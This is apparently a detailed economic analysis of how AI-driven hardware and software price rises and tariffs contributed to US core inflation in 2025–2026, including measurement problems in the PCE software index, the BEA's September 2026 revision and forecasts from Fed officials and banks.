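The effects of AI and tariffs on prices are hardest to separate for products exposed to both. A laptop imported from China in 2025 could cost more because of a tariff, because its memory had become more expensive, or because the shop expected one of those things to happen. In their April article, Mehrotra and Waugh suggested that companies may have raised the price of video equipment because they expected tariffs that never came.

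In the August study, all of this would count as AI's contribution. For each percentage point of the category's price rise that came from tariffs, 0.024 percentage points of core inflation would move from AI's contribution to that of tariffs. If tariffs caused, for illustration, 4 points of the 18.7-point swing, AI's contribution would drop from 0.45 to 0.35 points and that of tariffs would rise to between 0.33 and 0.48, so AI's would no longer be clearly larger.

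Metals could create an error in the opposite direction. Cars and appliances contain a lot of steel and aluminum, so their predicted tariff effect is large. If data centers also push up metal prices, these products will cost more for a second reason, and fitting a line through prices and tariff exposure may count some of that increase as a tariff effect. Goldman's estimate for metals is only 5 basis points, so this error is probably small.

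Some of the increase can't be assigned to either cause even in principle, because a tariff is a percentage of a product's import price. In another invented example, a memory shortage raises a laptop's import price before tariffs from $500 to $600. The shortage alone would add $100, and a 10 percent tariff alone would add $50. Together they add $160. The extra $10 is the tariff on the $100 price increase, so it depends on both causes.

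Computer prices rose fastest after the emergency tariffs on Chinese goods had ended, which helps somewhat in separating the effect of AI from that of tariffs. But a 12-month rate for July 2026 includes the autumn of 2025, when those tariffs were in force and some sellers were probably still passing on their cost.

### The part neither cause explains

Core inflation was 3.3 percent in July, or 1.3 points above 2 percent. Subtracting the Minneapolis estimates for both causes gives

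1.3 − 0.45 − (0.23 to 0.38) = about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points.

AI and tariffs together would then explain somewhat more than half of the excess. The study finds that core inflation would still be about 1 point above target without tariffs, and AI accounts for less than half of that point. The News International took that remaining point as evidence that AI hardware costs are a "structural piece" of inflation, but the study does not claim that AI's effect is permanent.

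The true remainder is probably larger. Mehrotra and Waugh measured both effects against 2015 to 2019, when core inflation averaged about 1.6 percent, below the Fed's target. Comparing July's 3.3 percent with the same baseline leaves 0.9 to 1.0 points unexplained. CIBC avoided most of this problem by choosing a period in which total inflation averaged roughly 2 percent.

Apart from AI and tariffs, whatever is keeping core inflation high seems to be mainly in services. According to Mehrotra and Waugh, core goods were adding a little over 0.7 percentage points more to core inflation than they did before the pandemic. Their estimates for AI and tariffs add up to between 0.68 and 0.83 points, which is roughly the whole increase. CIBC also lists persistent inflation in services other than housing as a cause, along with the effects of the war with Iran on both energy and core prices.

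Some of this inflation predates both the AI price surge and the 2025 tariffs. The Richmond Fed's *Are We There Yet?* estimates that trend inflation, the part that persists after temporary swings, has been between 2.5 and 3.0 percent since the third quarter of 2023. Removing AI and tariffs from July's core rate leaves about 2.5 to 2.6 percent, close to the bottom of that range. On these figures, the United States would still have an inflation problem without AI and tariffs, though a milder one.

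Goldman is more optimistic. According to Cnfol's summary of the bank's October note, inflation exceeds the target by 1 point for reasons other than AI, and tariffs and the energy shock from the conflict with Iran account for 0.9 points of that. But adding that 1 point and another 0.45 points for AI to the 2 percent target gives core inflation of nearly 3.5 percent, well above the 3.0 percent that JRJ reports for August. The figures may refer to different months or methods, so Goldman's apparently complete explanation is hard to rely on.

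Bowman's breakdown falls between these views. If AI, tariffs and energy each explain about a quarter of the excess, something else explains the remaining quarter, around 0.3 points.

### Has AI overtaken tariffs?

AI's effect on inflation caught up with that of tariffs during the year. In *The economic outlook and monetary policy* (November 2025), Fed governor Lisa Cook estimated that core inflation through September would have been about 2.3 percent without tariffs, half a point lower than it was. By that estimate, tariffs explained more than half of the 0.8-point gap between core inflation and the target. A year later, their share of the gap was about a quarter, the same as AI's, by Bowman's estimate. In *Economic outlook* (July 2026), Cook said that tariff-related price increases seemed "mostly behind us" and that inflation had risen anyway.

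It is much less certain whether AI now adds more to inflation than tariffs do. AI's effect is slightly larger in the Minneapolis figures, and Mehrotra and Waugh describe it as "at least as large". For core goods alone, the subject of the September remark, these figures imply that in July AI was adding about 1.9 percentage points to inflation and tariffs were adding 1.0 to 1.6.

Higher estimates of the tariff effect would put tariffs ahead of AI. In a note to their August study, Mehrotra and Waugh cite an estimate by Fed Board economists that tariffs were adding 0.8 points to core PCE inflation in February, and one by New York economists of about 0.8 points on the overall CPI. Both estimates date from around the peak of the tariff effect. If the effect then shrank by a third, as the New York team's estimate for goods did by August, tariffs were still adding about 0.5 points, somewhat more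 than AI.

Goldman's view of the data supports the same conclusion. If only half of its 45 basis points are genuine price increases, AI's effect is a little over 0.2 percentage points, which is at or below the bottom of the Minneapolis range for tariffs. AI has clearly added more to inflation than tariffs only if one accepts the official price index as it stands, uses the pre-pandemic trend in computer prices and takes one of the lower estimates for tariffs.

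The evidence best supports the view that AI and tariffs were adding about equally to inflation by the summer of 2026, with AI's effect growing and the tariffs' effect shrinking. This is consistent with what the participants said in September. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim, made in some of the coverage, that AI had replaced tariffs as the main reason goods prices were rising.

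## How much of the measured rise comes from the way prices are recorded?

Recording problems probably account for a quarter to a half of AI's measured effect on core inflation. Nearly all of this error is in one small category, computer software and accessories. The prices of computers and other devices also rose, but the same recording problems don't explain those increases.

The main analysis is a Fed staff note by Barbarino and colleagues, dated 22 May 2026. From November 2025 to March 2026, core goods prices in the PCE index rose at an annual rate of 5.5 percent, and software and accessories accounted for just over half of that. Without them, the rate would have been 2.7 percent, still well above the historical average of almost zero.

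Software had been getting cheaper by about 5 percent a year for 25 years. Recorded prices then rose about 20 percent in four months, an annual rate of 73 percent. The previous record was barely a third of that rate. The surge continued into the spring, and software and accessories made up 60 percent of core goods inflation in the six months to April, according to GSFM's *Computer Software And Accessories Impact On Core PCE Inflation* (2026). The note treats some of the rise as real but identifies faults in how the two statistical agencies record software prices.

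### Flash drives in the price of software

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produces the CPI, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) produces the PCE index. Both indexes have a category called "computer software and accessories". The CPI version covers software, apps and video games, along with flash drives and blank discs. The PCE version contains no physical accessories. Software publishers supply 84 percent of it, and data processing and hosting companies supply the other 16 percent.

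Until September 2026, the BEA took the price change for its category directly from the CPI series. It borrows many CPI series in this way, which works well when the products match. Here they didn't, so a shortage of memory chips could raise the recorded price of software. An example with rounded numbers shows how:

1. Flash drives make up 10 percent of the CPI category and software the other 90 percent. Flash drives go up 70 percent, while software prices stay the same.
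2. The CPI series rises by 0.10 × 70 = 7 percent.
3. The BEA applies that 7 percent to everything in its own category, which contains no flash drives.
4. The category makes up 1.2 percent of the core PCE index, so it adds 0.012 × 7 = 0.08 percentage points to core inflation, although no software has become more expensive.

The core CPI does include flash drives, but the category's weight is so small that the same 7 percent would add only about 0.002 points.

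Barbarino and colleagues searched online shops to find out how much the prices of these products had risen. The 20 best-selling flash drives cost 69 percent more than in November, after almost no increase in the year before. Blank DVDs and CDs had barely changed in price, and Blu-ray discs cost 10 percent more. The BLS doesn't publish how much each product counts, so they gave the four equal weight. The average rise was 19.5 percent in four months, or an annual rate of about 71 percent.

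The authors also had to estimate how much of the CPI category flash drives and discs make up. Household spending data suggest 11 percent, which would mean these products contributed about a tenth of the rise in the series. A statistical model of how the series has moved with producer prices since January 2024 suggests 30 percent, which would raise their contribution to 21 of the 73 points. The note's main estimate uses the higher share, although the model fits the data loosely and the authors say they don't take it too literally.

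Their correction is to subtract the 21 points, which leaves 52 percent. But this treats 30 percent of the PCE category as if its price hadn't changed. Since the category contains only software and related services, the price rise for software should apply to all of it. On the note's own figures, that rise was

(73.1 − 21.1) ÷ 0.70 = 74.3 percent.

Correcting the mismatch this way changes almost nothing, because the flash drives and discs together had gone up about as fast as software.

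The result changes a lot if people buy mostly flash drives and few blank discs, which seems likely. If flash drives had an 11 percent share and their price rose 69 percent, they would account for more than 7 percentage points of the 20 percent increase over four months. Software would then have gone up about 14 percent, or 48 percent at an annual rate. With a 30 percent share, flash drives would account for the entire increase. The note's estimate that the mismatch explains about a quarter of the surge is therefore plausible but very uncertain.

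Software itself almost certainly became more expensive, because O'Trakoun found a record rise in producer prices for application software, a category that doesn't include flash drives.

### When the product changes along with the price

A price index is meant to compare the cost of the same thing at two dates, so statisticians try to remove the part of a price rise that reflects a better product, a step called quality adjustment. The BLS makes no explicit quality adjustment for software. It follows the price of the same product from month to month and switches to a substitute when that product disappears.

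This used to work reasonably well. When a company released a better version of a program, shops cut the price of the old one. The index recorded the discount, which indirectly reflected the value of the new features. A subscription has no old version to discount, because the company keeps updating the same product.

Suppose an office subscription goes from $100 to $130 a year when the seller adds an AI assistant. The index records a 30 percent rise. If customers value the assistant at $20, they now pay $130 for something worth $120 at the old prices, so the quality-adjusted rise is about 8 percent.

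Heavier use creates a similar problem. If customers make more requests to an AI feature and the company raises its flat fee to cover the extra computing, part of the increase pays for more service, but the index records the whole increase as a higher price.

Barbarino and colleagues had no direct measure of what AI features are worth to consumers, so they compared the test scores of successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini from around the start and end of the period. Scores improved by an average of 39.4 percent across 117 comparisons. They regard this as a likely upper limit on how much consumer software improved, and calculate the effect if it improved by only a quarter or half as much.

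A quarter of the gain is 9.85 percent in four months, or 32.6 percent at an annual rate. Dividing the software price rise by this improvement gives

1.743 ÷ 1.326 = 1.31,

so quality-adjusted software prices rose at an annual rate of about 31 percent, compared with 74 percent before the adjustment. The table shows the note's results for the whole category, with prices and inflation at annual rates.

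| November 2025 to March 2026 | Software and accessories | Added to core inflation (points) | Added to core goods inflation (points) | Core goods inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 73.1% | 0.66 | 2.80 | 5.5% |
| Corrected for the mismatch | 52.0% | 0.50 | 2.14 | 4.8% |
| Also adjusted for a quarter of the AI gain | 22.0% | 0.24 | 1.01 | 3.7% |
| Also adjusted for half of the AI gain | 1.1% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.7% |
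| If software had followed its long-term trend | −5.3% | −0.07 | −0.28 | 2.4% |

The last row is an upper limit because it assumes that the entire departure from the old trend was an error. The paper concludes that measurement error may explain between a quarter and well over half of the category's contribution to core inflation.

The direction of the quality error is convincing, but its estimated size is mostly guesswork. Test scores are a poor guide to value. When an AI model goes from 50 to 70 percent correct, its score rises by 40 percent. When a model goes from 90 to 95 percent, its score rises by less than 6 percent, even though its mistakes fall by half. Neither figure measures what a household would pay for the change. The note also applies the adjustment to all software and apps, including those with no AI features.

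The third and fourth rows are calculated using the subtraction that corrects the mismatch. Applying the 31 percent rise to the whole category instead would raise the category's contribution in the third row from 0.24 to about 0.33 points. Even so, a fairly modest quality adjustment would remove half of the published contribution.

In a June column about the note, Mike Dolan of Reuters argued that the price rises were "very real" whatever the doubts about method. That is true for a subscriber's budget, because someone who never opens the AI assistant still pays $30 more a year. There were also signs of higher costs. Producer prices for data processing and hosting have risen 1.9 percent a year since the pandemic, about a percentage point faster than before.

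### What the BEA changed in September 2026

The BEA announced a new method in June and introduced it on 30 September, revising its figures back to the start of 2021. According to the BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the price of software and accessories now comes from a mix of three series: the old CPI series, producer prices for video game publishing, and producer prices for hosting and related IT services.

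This partly corrects the mismatch. The CPI series still includes flash drives, but it is now only one of three sources, and the new sources cover products that are actually in the PCE category. Rugaber reported in *Inflation cooled slightly last month even as consumers stepped up spending* (2026) that the change reduced the weight of computer accessories that the AI buildout had made more expensive.

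The BEA's description of the change doesn't mention a quality adjustment for new software features. It also leaves open whether the category is too large. The category's weight is based on $95 billion of consumer sales, or about $750 per US household, but households reported spending about $35 on software, apps and portable memory in 2024. Part of this gap may come from video game subscriptions, which the CPI counts elsewhere. JRJ reports that Goldman Sachs thinks the BEA's source data overstate sales to consumers.

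Goldman therefore expected some of the error to remain. In June it estimated that, even with the new method, software would make core inflation look about 0.1 percentage points too high in May and up to 0.3 points at the peak, according to 龙 in *美国要改“统计方法”了！* ("The US is changing its statistical methods!").

### The effect on the published figures

The revision was larger than most forecasts. In July, Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) reported a consensus forecast that it would lower core inflation by about 0.2 percentage points, the same as the Fed staff's estimate in September. The table compares the staff's estimates with the figures published on 30 September, as reported in Mutikani's *US inflation rises below expectations in August; consumer spending robust* (2026).

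| PCE inflation over 12 months | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| July, core, published | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| July, total, published | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| August, core, staff estimate | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| August, core, published | Not published | 3.0% |
| August, total, staff estimate | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| August, total, published | Not published | 3.4% |

July gives the cleanest comparison because the BEA published that month's figures both before and after the revision. The revision lowered July core inflation by 0.3 points, but not all of that came from the new methods, because the BEA also added more complete source data, as it does every autumn. For August, the 0.4-point gap between the staff's old-method estimate and the published rate also includes any error in the staff's forecast.

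Besides software, the BEA also revised how it prices portfolio management, the service of investing clients' money. Managers often charge a percentage of the portfolio's value, so when share prices rise by 20 percent, the fee does too. The old method counted that as a 20 percent price increase. The new one uses hours worked in the industry to measure how much service clients receive. If hours rise by 5 percent while fees rise by 20 percent, the recorded price rises by about 14 percent.

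The change for portfolio management probably mattered more than the one for software. Portfolio management had added 0.37 points to core inflation in the year to May. Bloomberg Economics estimated that the new method would reduce this by 0.13 points, according to 杨's *降通胀靠统计局？* ("Relying on the statistics bureau to lower inflation?"), while UBS estimated a reduction of 0.21. Goldman's estimates for May were 0.1 to 0.15 points for portfolio management and 0.05 to 0.1 for software. A third change, to legal services, added about 0.04 points to inflation.

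Of the three changes, only the one for software affects core goods, because portfolio management and legal services are services. Core goods make up less than a quarter of the core index, so lowering core inflation by 0.05 to 0.1 points means lowering core goods inflation by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points. That correction is modest compared with the 1.9 points that the Minneapolis Fed's figures imply AI was adding to core goods inflation in July.

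The participants who discussed core goods in September spoke two weeks before the revised figures came out. They knew that the method was about to change, but not that core inflation would be 3.0 percent. By the time the public read their remarks on 7 October, the data behind them were out of date. But their point about direction doesn't depend on the old figures. Under the new method, core inflation rose from 3.0 percent in August to 3.1 percent in September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Core PCE Inflation Rises to 3.1% in the Year Through September*, 2026), and then to 3.3 percent in October.

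A lower reading also doesn't mean that shoppers faced less pressure. Mike Reid, an economist at the Royal Bank of Canada, made this point just before the release, according to 李 in *美8月PCE今夜揭晓* ("US August PCE out tonight"). The BEA's change to its record of past inflation didn't change the prices people had paid.

### Was the choice of changes fair?

According to 龙, UBS thought the BEA's choice of which series to revise looked designed to lower inflation. The bank noted that portfolio management and software were two of the four largest contributors to core inflation, and that the BEA had left alone other flawed series that weren't pushing inflation up, including the one for computers. UBS also objected that the BEA hadn't disclosed enough for outsiders to check the new methods. For legal services, for example, the BEA hadn't said which producer price series it would use or how much weight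 each would get. Goldman noted that the BEA hadn't disclosed the weights of the three parts of the new software index either.

The political setting made such suspicions more likely. Axios notes that President Trump had fired the head of the BLS after a weak jobs report and was demanding lower interest rates. Miran, who co-wrote the Fed note, was among the officials who most favored lower rates.

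But the faults are real. The published product lists include flash drives in the CPI category but not in the PCE category. Axios calls the changes "entirely defensible on technical grounds", and the revision to legal services probably raised inflation slightly. UBS's better argument is that the BEA left out other corrections, and that fixing only the errors that raise inflation could leave the index too low, even if each correction is right.

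### How much of the AI effect is left?

Goldman's October estimate is the best starting point because the bank was using the revised data by then. It attributed 0.45 percentage points to AI, of which 0.20 came from software and accessories, and it considered most of that 0.20 mismeasured. Removing all of the software part leaves 0.25 points. JRJ reports that a week earlier Goldman had estimated the overstatement from software's weight and missing quality adjustment at only about 0.1 points, which would leave 0.35. The range of 0.25 to 0.35 points is rough because the two notes measure slightly different things.

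The Minneapolis Fed's estimate leads to a similar result. Mehrotra and Waugh also arrived at 0.45 points, but from July data under the old method. Goldman expected the new software method to remove 0.05 to 0.1 points and a further 0.1 points of error to remain. Subtracting both leaves 0.25 to 0.3 points. Goldman made those estimates for May, so they may not fit July exactly. The two results don't independently confirm each other, since both calculations rely on Goldman's view of software.

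The CPI is another check because it gives software almost no weight. In May, Goldman estimated that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation over the past year but only 0.1 to core CPI inflation, according to Fortune (2026). The CPI figure understates the true effect because the CPI also gives little weight to computers. The figure also predates the price rises that Apple, Microsoft and others announced in the summer.

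Those increases in device prices are the best-supported part of the AI effect. Computer prices in the CPI kept rising through October, and flash drives can't have caused that because they are counted in the software category. The objection about missing quality adjustment is also weaker here, because Goldman criticizes the software index for lacking adjustments that statisticians already make for other technology products.

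The share of the increase that remains after correcting for measurement errors has probably grown during the year. In the spring, software accounted for much of the measured increase, and faults in its price index could have explained a large part of the apparent AI inflation. By October, the CPI's software index was lower than three months earlier, while computer prices were still rising.

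## Will AI investment keep inflation high, or will its effect pass?

Memory chip prices will probably add much less to inflation by the end of 2027. AI investment could still keep inflation high if it pushes total demand beyond what the economy can produce, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the long run AI may lower inflation by making workers more productive, but there is little sign of this so far.

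Core PCE inflation was still rising in October. It reached 3.3 percent, the highest rate in three years and above the 3.2 percent economists had expected, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026).

### The case that the shortage will end

Goldman Sachs has published the most specific forecast. In October, its economists expected AI's contribution to core PCE inflation to peak at 0.5 percentage points at the end of 2026 and fall to 0.1 points by the end of 2027, Almazora reports. They called the effect "meaningful but moderate" and "likely near its peak".

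The forecast can hold even if memory stays expensive, as long as its price rises more slowly. In early July 2026, an 8-gigabyte module of DDR5, a common type of working memory, cost about $148, up from $35 a year earlier, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Another increase of the same percentage would bring the price to more than $600 by July 2027. Goldman's stock analysts saw little room for further increases in memory prices, according to Wallstreetcn's account of a note from 22 September.

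The Minneapolis Fed's method shows how quickly the effect could shrink. Video and information processing equipment makes up 2.4 percent of the core PCE index. The table uses a baseline in which equipment prices in this category would fall by 3 percent a year without AI.

| Price change over a year | Difference from trend (points) | AI's effect on core inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Up 12 percent, as in the year to July 2026 | 15 | 0.36 |
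| No change | 3 | 0.07 |
| Down 3 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Down 10 percent | −7 | −0.17 |

If prices stayed at their high level for a year, about four-fifths of the effect would disappear. If memory supply caught up and devices became much cheaper, AI would lower inflation for a while.

Goldman's forecast of 10 basis points is still hard to meet, because Goldman estimates that electricity alone adds 5 to 10. Unless the pressure from electricity eases too, computer and software prices would have to be changing at close to their normal rate by the end of 2027.

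Goldman also expects overall core inflation to fall to 2.2 percent by December 2027, according to JRJ. There is reason for caution, because the published rate for August 2026 was 0.7 points above the bank's forecast. Goldman attributes about three-quarters of that miss to measurement problems and one-time causes that should fade. This may be correct, but the one-time causes included a war and a memory shortage, and the 2027 forecast could also miss new ones.

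### The case that the economy is overheating

Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, thinks the price pressure has spread well beyond a few scarce products. "This is starting to feel like aggregate overheating," he told the news site Semafor in October, according to Almazora. Aggregate overheating means that people and companies throughout the economy are trying to buy more than it can produce at stable prices. Goolsbee said prices were rising even in industries that neither supply data centers nor work closely with those that do. In another interview, he described businesses in the Chicago district competing with technology companies for "the same electricians, the same components, the same land".

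Goolsbee repeated the warning in November. After the October CPI report, he drew attention to services inflation (EconoTimes' *U.S. CPI Rose 0.4% Month Over Month as Goolsbee Flagged Services Inflation* (2026)). On 19 November, he called inflation "borderline disturbingly high" and said AI investment was indirectly raising service prices (CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026)).

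Data center spending can affect a restaurant's prices even though the restaurant buys few memory chips. Electricians and builders who earn more on data center projects have more to spend on meals out. Other construction companies may have to raise pay to keep their workers. People who own AI shares feel richer when the shares go up, and they spend some of the gain. With more customers and higher wage bills, the restaurant raises its prices.

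Several other officials share at least part of this view. John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, said on 9 July that AI-driven demand was now the main inflation concern, MacroMicro reports. He argued that a sustained rise in demand relative to supply would not be a temporary shock. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said on 19 November that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). In September, some officials worried that demand could grow faster than supply. The remark in the October minutes about price pressure spreading to other industries is close to what Goolsbee had said two weeks earlier, though the minutes don't name the speakers.

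Overheating can keep inflation up for longer than a shortage that raises prices once. Suppose AI investment lifts total spending to 1 percent above what the economy can produce and keeps it there for three years. By CIBC's rule, this adds 0.1 percentage points to inflation in each of those years. JRJ reports that Goolsbee also worries that people will come to expect high inflation. Workers would then ask for larger pay rises and companies would raise prices in advance, which could keep inflation high after the original cause had gone.

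Estimates from CIBC and Furman weaken this case because they put the effect on inflation at only about 0.06 to 0.13 percentage points in 2026. Overheating from AI would keep inflation far above 2 percent only if prices responded much more strongly to excess demand than these estimates assume, or if investment grew much more.

### The case that AI will lower inflation

Kevin Warsh made this argument before becoming Fed chair. In an article in November 2025, Warsh called AI an important force for lower inflation because it would raise productivity and make the United States more competitive, according to Wallstreetcn. Productivity here means output per hour of work. Its link to prices runs through the labor cost of each unit a company produces:

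growth in labor cost per unit ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity.

If hourly pay rises 4 percent and productivity rises 1.5 percent, labor costs per unit rise 2.5 percent. If AI lifts productivity growth to 2.5 percent, labor costs per unit rise only 1.5 percent. Companies can then raise prices more slowly without losing profit, and the economy can grow faster without more inflation.

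The example assumes that pay doesn't start growing faster when productivity does. If annual pay growth also rose by one percentage point, labor costs per unit would rise as fast as before.

The timing is a bigger problem, because the spending comes before the productivity gains. Shareholders can also spend their profits as soon as share prices rise on hopes of higher productivity. A correct forecast that AI will make the economy more productive in 2030 can therefore raise demand in 2026, before the economy can produce more.

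Warsh's remarks about AI have become more cautious since he took office. At the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole in August, he asked whether AI would cause a sustained rise in productivity, "And if so, when?" At International Monetary Fund meetings in Thailand in October, he called AI investment a shock to prices and demand, Almazora reports. He said central bankers had "got to recognize this as a shock", but he still expected gains in wealth and productivity over time. EconoTimes' *Fed Chair Warsh Says AI Could Boost US Economic Productivity* (2026) places those gains in the "medium term".

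On 16 November, Warsh told a Fed conference in San Francisco that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and sustain faster growth. But Warsh didn't mention inflation, although many colleagues were blaming data centers for higher prices, as Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, points out. Warsh described three scenarios for the economy and called them illustrations, not forecasts, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026):

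- AI raises productivity, workers and investors share the benefits widely, and the economy stays close to full employment.
- Growth is fast, but automation replaces enough jobs to raise unemployment.
- The expected profits don't arrive, share prices fall and the economy slows.

Warsh has not withdrawn the prediction he made in 2025, but he now acknowledges that a period of higher prices will come first, without saying how long it might last. A task force he set up to study AI's effects on the economy is due to make recommendations by the end of 2026.

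### Lisa Cook's forecast: pressure now, modest relief later

Fed governor Lisa Cook made all three arguments at Oakland Tech Week on 28 September, in *Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy* (2026). She thought part of the surge in chip, computer and software prices reflected a shift in spending toward AI and should ease as supply catches up. According to Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, she was more concerned about data centers raising costs elsewhere by drawing on construction, labor and energy that the whole economy uses. Wallstreetcn reports that she linked competition for these resources to a rise of about 5 percent in electricity and water costs over the past year, and added that gains in AI shares were encouraging people to spend.

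Cook expected productivity to bring "modest disinflation within the next few years", meaning somewhat slower price increases. But Cook did not expect it to come soon enough to offset "the broadening inflationary pressure later this year". Core inflation has risen since, as Cook predicted, although energy costs could also explain the rise.

Three days later, Cook named AI's effect on inflation as one of the main concerns for 2027. Cook said the pressures "may not resolve very quickly" (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*). Goldman's forecast is only for the effect at the end of 2027, so it is compatible with a difficult start to that year.

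Cook also asked where the next supply bottlenecks would be. Her question is a serious objection to any forecast based only on memory chips. If memory becomes easier to get in 2027, the buildout may run short of something else, such as gas turbines or electricians. Each shortage would end as predicted, but new ones would keep adding to inflation. How much they added would depend on what was scarce. A turbine shortage would raise the price of electricity, which core inflation excludes, and would affect laptop prices much less than a memory shortage does.

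### When will memory supply catch up?

New factories are unlikely to end the shortage by themselves in 2027. Plants that manufacturers began planning when prices jumped in early 2026 may produce little before 2028. Until then, extra supply must come mainly from projects already under way and higher output at existing plants. Goldman's forecast for 2027 therefore depends more on memory prices leveling off than on the shortage ending.

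In their Fed staff paper, Carollo and colleagues are less optimistic about the near term. They think the prices of some important data center inputs may rise further for a time, because demand is growing faster than production capacity. But most of their analysis is three to four months older than Goldman's notes.

Demand for memory could also slow if AI needs less hardware. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models about three times more efficient each year, which could let a company do the same work with fewer chips. But people also use AI more when it gets cheaper, and if usage triples too, the need for hardware stays the same. Prices have risen despite the efficiency gains, so growth in demand has evidently more than offset them.

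Retail prices give some support to the idea that the peak is near. Computer prices rose nearly 10 percent in the year to September, according to *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026), but the monthly increase had slowed to 0.5 percent by October. At that pace, prices would rise by about 6 percent a year, which is much slower than in the summer but still well above the old trend of falling prices. One month's figure is too uncertain to show the trend, and large manufacturers may face further cost increases as their old memory contracts run out.

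Pressure on electricity prices will probably outlast the memory shortage. Goldman expects data centers' share of US electricity use to rise from about 6 percent to 11 percent by the end of 2030, according to ifeng. Household power bills could therefore keep rising after laptop prices settle, which would affect total inflation more than core inflation.

### Are companies still raising their investment plans?

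Investment plans grew during 2026. In May, Cook said companies had announced roughly $1.5 trillion in data center investment, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). In September, Cook put total AI-related investment at $2 trillion and said companies had spent only a small part of it, Wallstreetcn reports. The two totals may cover different kinds of spending, so the increase of a third is only a rough guide. Carollo and colleagues expected data center investment to rise further as work on many announced projects intensifies.

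Companies have a large backlog of planned projects, so demand for chips and workers is unlikely to drop suddenly unless they cancel them. But the effect on total demand depends on how fast yearly spending grows. The AI industry will invest about $1 trillion in 2027, or roughly 3 percent of GDP, according to a Reuters report that Almazora cites. The four largest investors alone planned to spend about $720 billion in 2026, so the increase for the whole industry may be no more than $280 billion, or about 0.8 percent of GDP.

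Much of that would go to foreign factories, since by Furman's figures imported equipment made up about three-quarters of the extra data center spending. If the same proportion holds in 2027, the increase would add only about 0.2 percent of GDP to demand for American products and workers. That estimate excludes extra spending by people whose shares have gone up. The increase would still put upward pressure on memory prices, because Samsung and SK Hynix sell to data centers around the world.

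Investment could also fall sooner than planned. Axios reports that by June, companies and investors had begun to question publicly whether the gains from using AI justified its high cost. If hyperscalers canceled orders, memory makers would have chips to spare for phones and laptops, and prices could fall within months. AI's effect on inflation would then pass, though for a different reason than the one Goldman gives. Share prices would likely fall and unemployment rise, as in Warsh's scenario.

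### What services prices and wages show

If AI investment is overheating the economy, prices should be rising faster in services, which use few of the scarce products. The October CPI report fits that prediction. Core consumer prices rose 0.3 percent in the month, a tenth of a point more than economists had forecast. Restaurant prices rose 0.5 percent, the most since January 2024, and air fares and delivery charges also jumped, according to Rugaber. Riccardo Trezzi, a former Fed economist, called inflation "broad, persistent, a little bit everywhere". He estimated that core CPI inflation had risen from 2.6 to 2.8 percent, using rough figures for the prices the government didn't collect in October 2025.

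Broad inflation doesn't have to come from AI, however. Rugaber links the increases in restaurant prices, air fares and delivery charges to fuel, which became more expensive because of the war with Iran. Streaming subscriptions also went up, and Rugaber lists streaming among the services that have little to do with either oil or AI. Disney, for example, raised the price of one ad-supported bundle from $11.99 to $12.49 a month.

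The timing also suggests that other causes contributed. Core PCE inflation rose by 0.3 percentage points between August and October, while Goldman expected AI's contribution to rise by only 0.05 points between mid-October and the end of the year. Goldman's estimate doesn't include AI's effect on total demand, so it could miss part of the increase. But CIBC put that effect at only 0.13 points for the whole year, so demand from AI probably didn't cause most of the two-month rise.

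Economic growth is better evidence of overheating. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, Xinhua reports, up from a first estimate of 3.4 percent. Axios attributed the revision partly to business investment in AI and partly to consumer spending. Unemployment was low in October, at 4.1 percent, but inflation-adjusted consumer spending fell slightly that month, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. These figures cover too short a period to show whether demand has cooled or will stay high.

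Wages give little support to the overheating argument so far. If data centers were causing serious worker shortages, construction pay should be rising fastest where companies are building most, but Goldman's comparison of states didn't find that pattern. In May, however, Cook listed construction labor among the things AI demand was making more expensive. Both can be true if electricians travel between states for work, which would spread the effect on pay across the country. A comparison of states would also miss the effect of spending by shareholders, who live all over the country.

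Goldman also found that US labor costs per unit of output were growing at close to their pre-pandemic average, according to Wallstreetcn. Over several years, labor costs are the main influence on the price of services other than housing, so if they keep growing at this pace, service inflation should eventually slow. This growth rate is probably the best evidence against Goolsbee's view, though wages tend to respond late when an economy overheats. Faster growth in these costs during 2027 would be a much stronger warning than another increase in computer prices.

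### Has AI raised productivity yet?

US productivity has grown quickly, but AI doesn't seem to be the main reason. Output per hour had grown by about 2.5 percent a year over two years, according to a 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, it grew by 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Productivity growth may have held inflation down, but not enough to bring it to 2 percent.

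Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on productivity across the economy so far. The recent improvement in productivity mostly began before generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, came into wide use. As of mid-2026, most companies still used AI lightly or not at all. If the current gains have other causes, AI could add to them later, but those causes could also fade before AI's contribution arrives.

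On 12 November, Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed compared ten-year averages of productivity growth going back more than a century (Daly, 2026, *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum*). Electrification brought a large and lasting increase, and the internet a smaller one. Enthusiasts had predicted that AI would have a greater effect than electrification, but Daly said that "right now it doesn't look quite there".

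A ten-year average of productivity growth would rise slowly even if AI were working well. If AI had raised productivity growth by a full percentage point in each of the past three years, the average would be only 0.3 points higher. Daly's comparison is good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed the economy, but it is a weak guide to what AI will do next.

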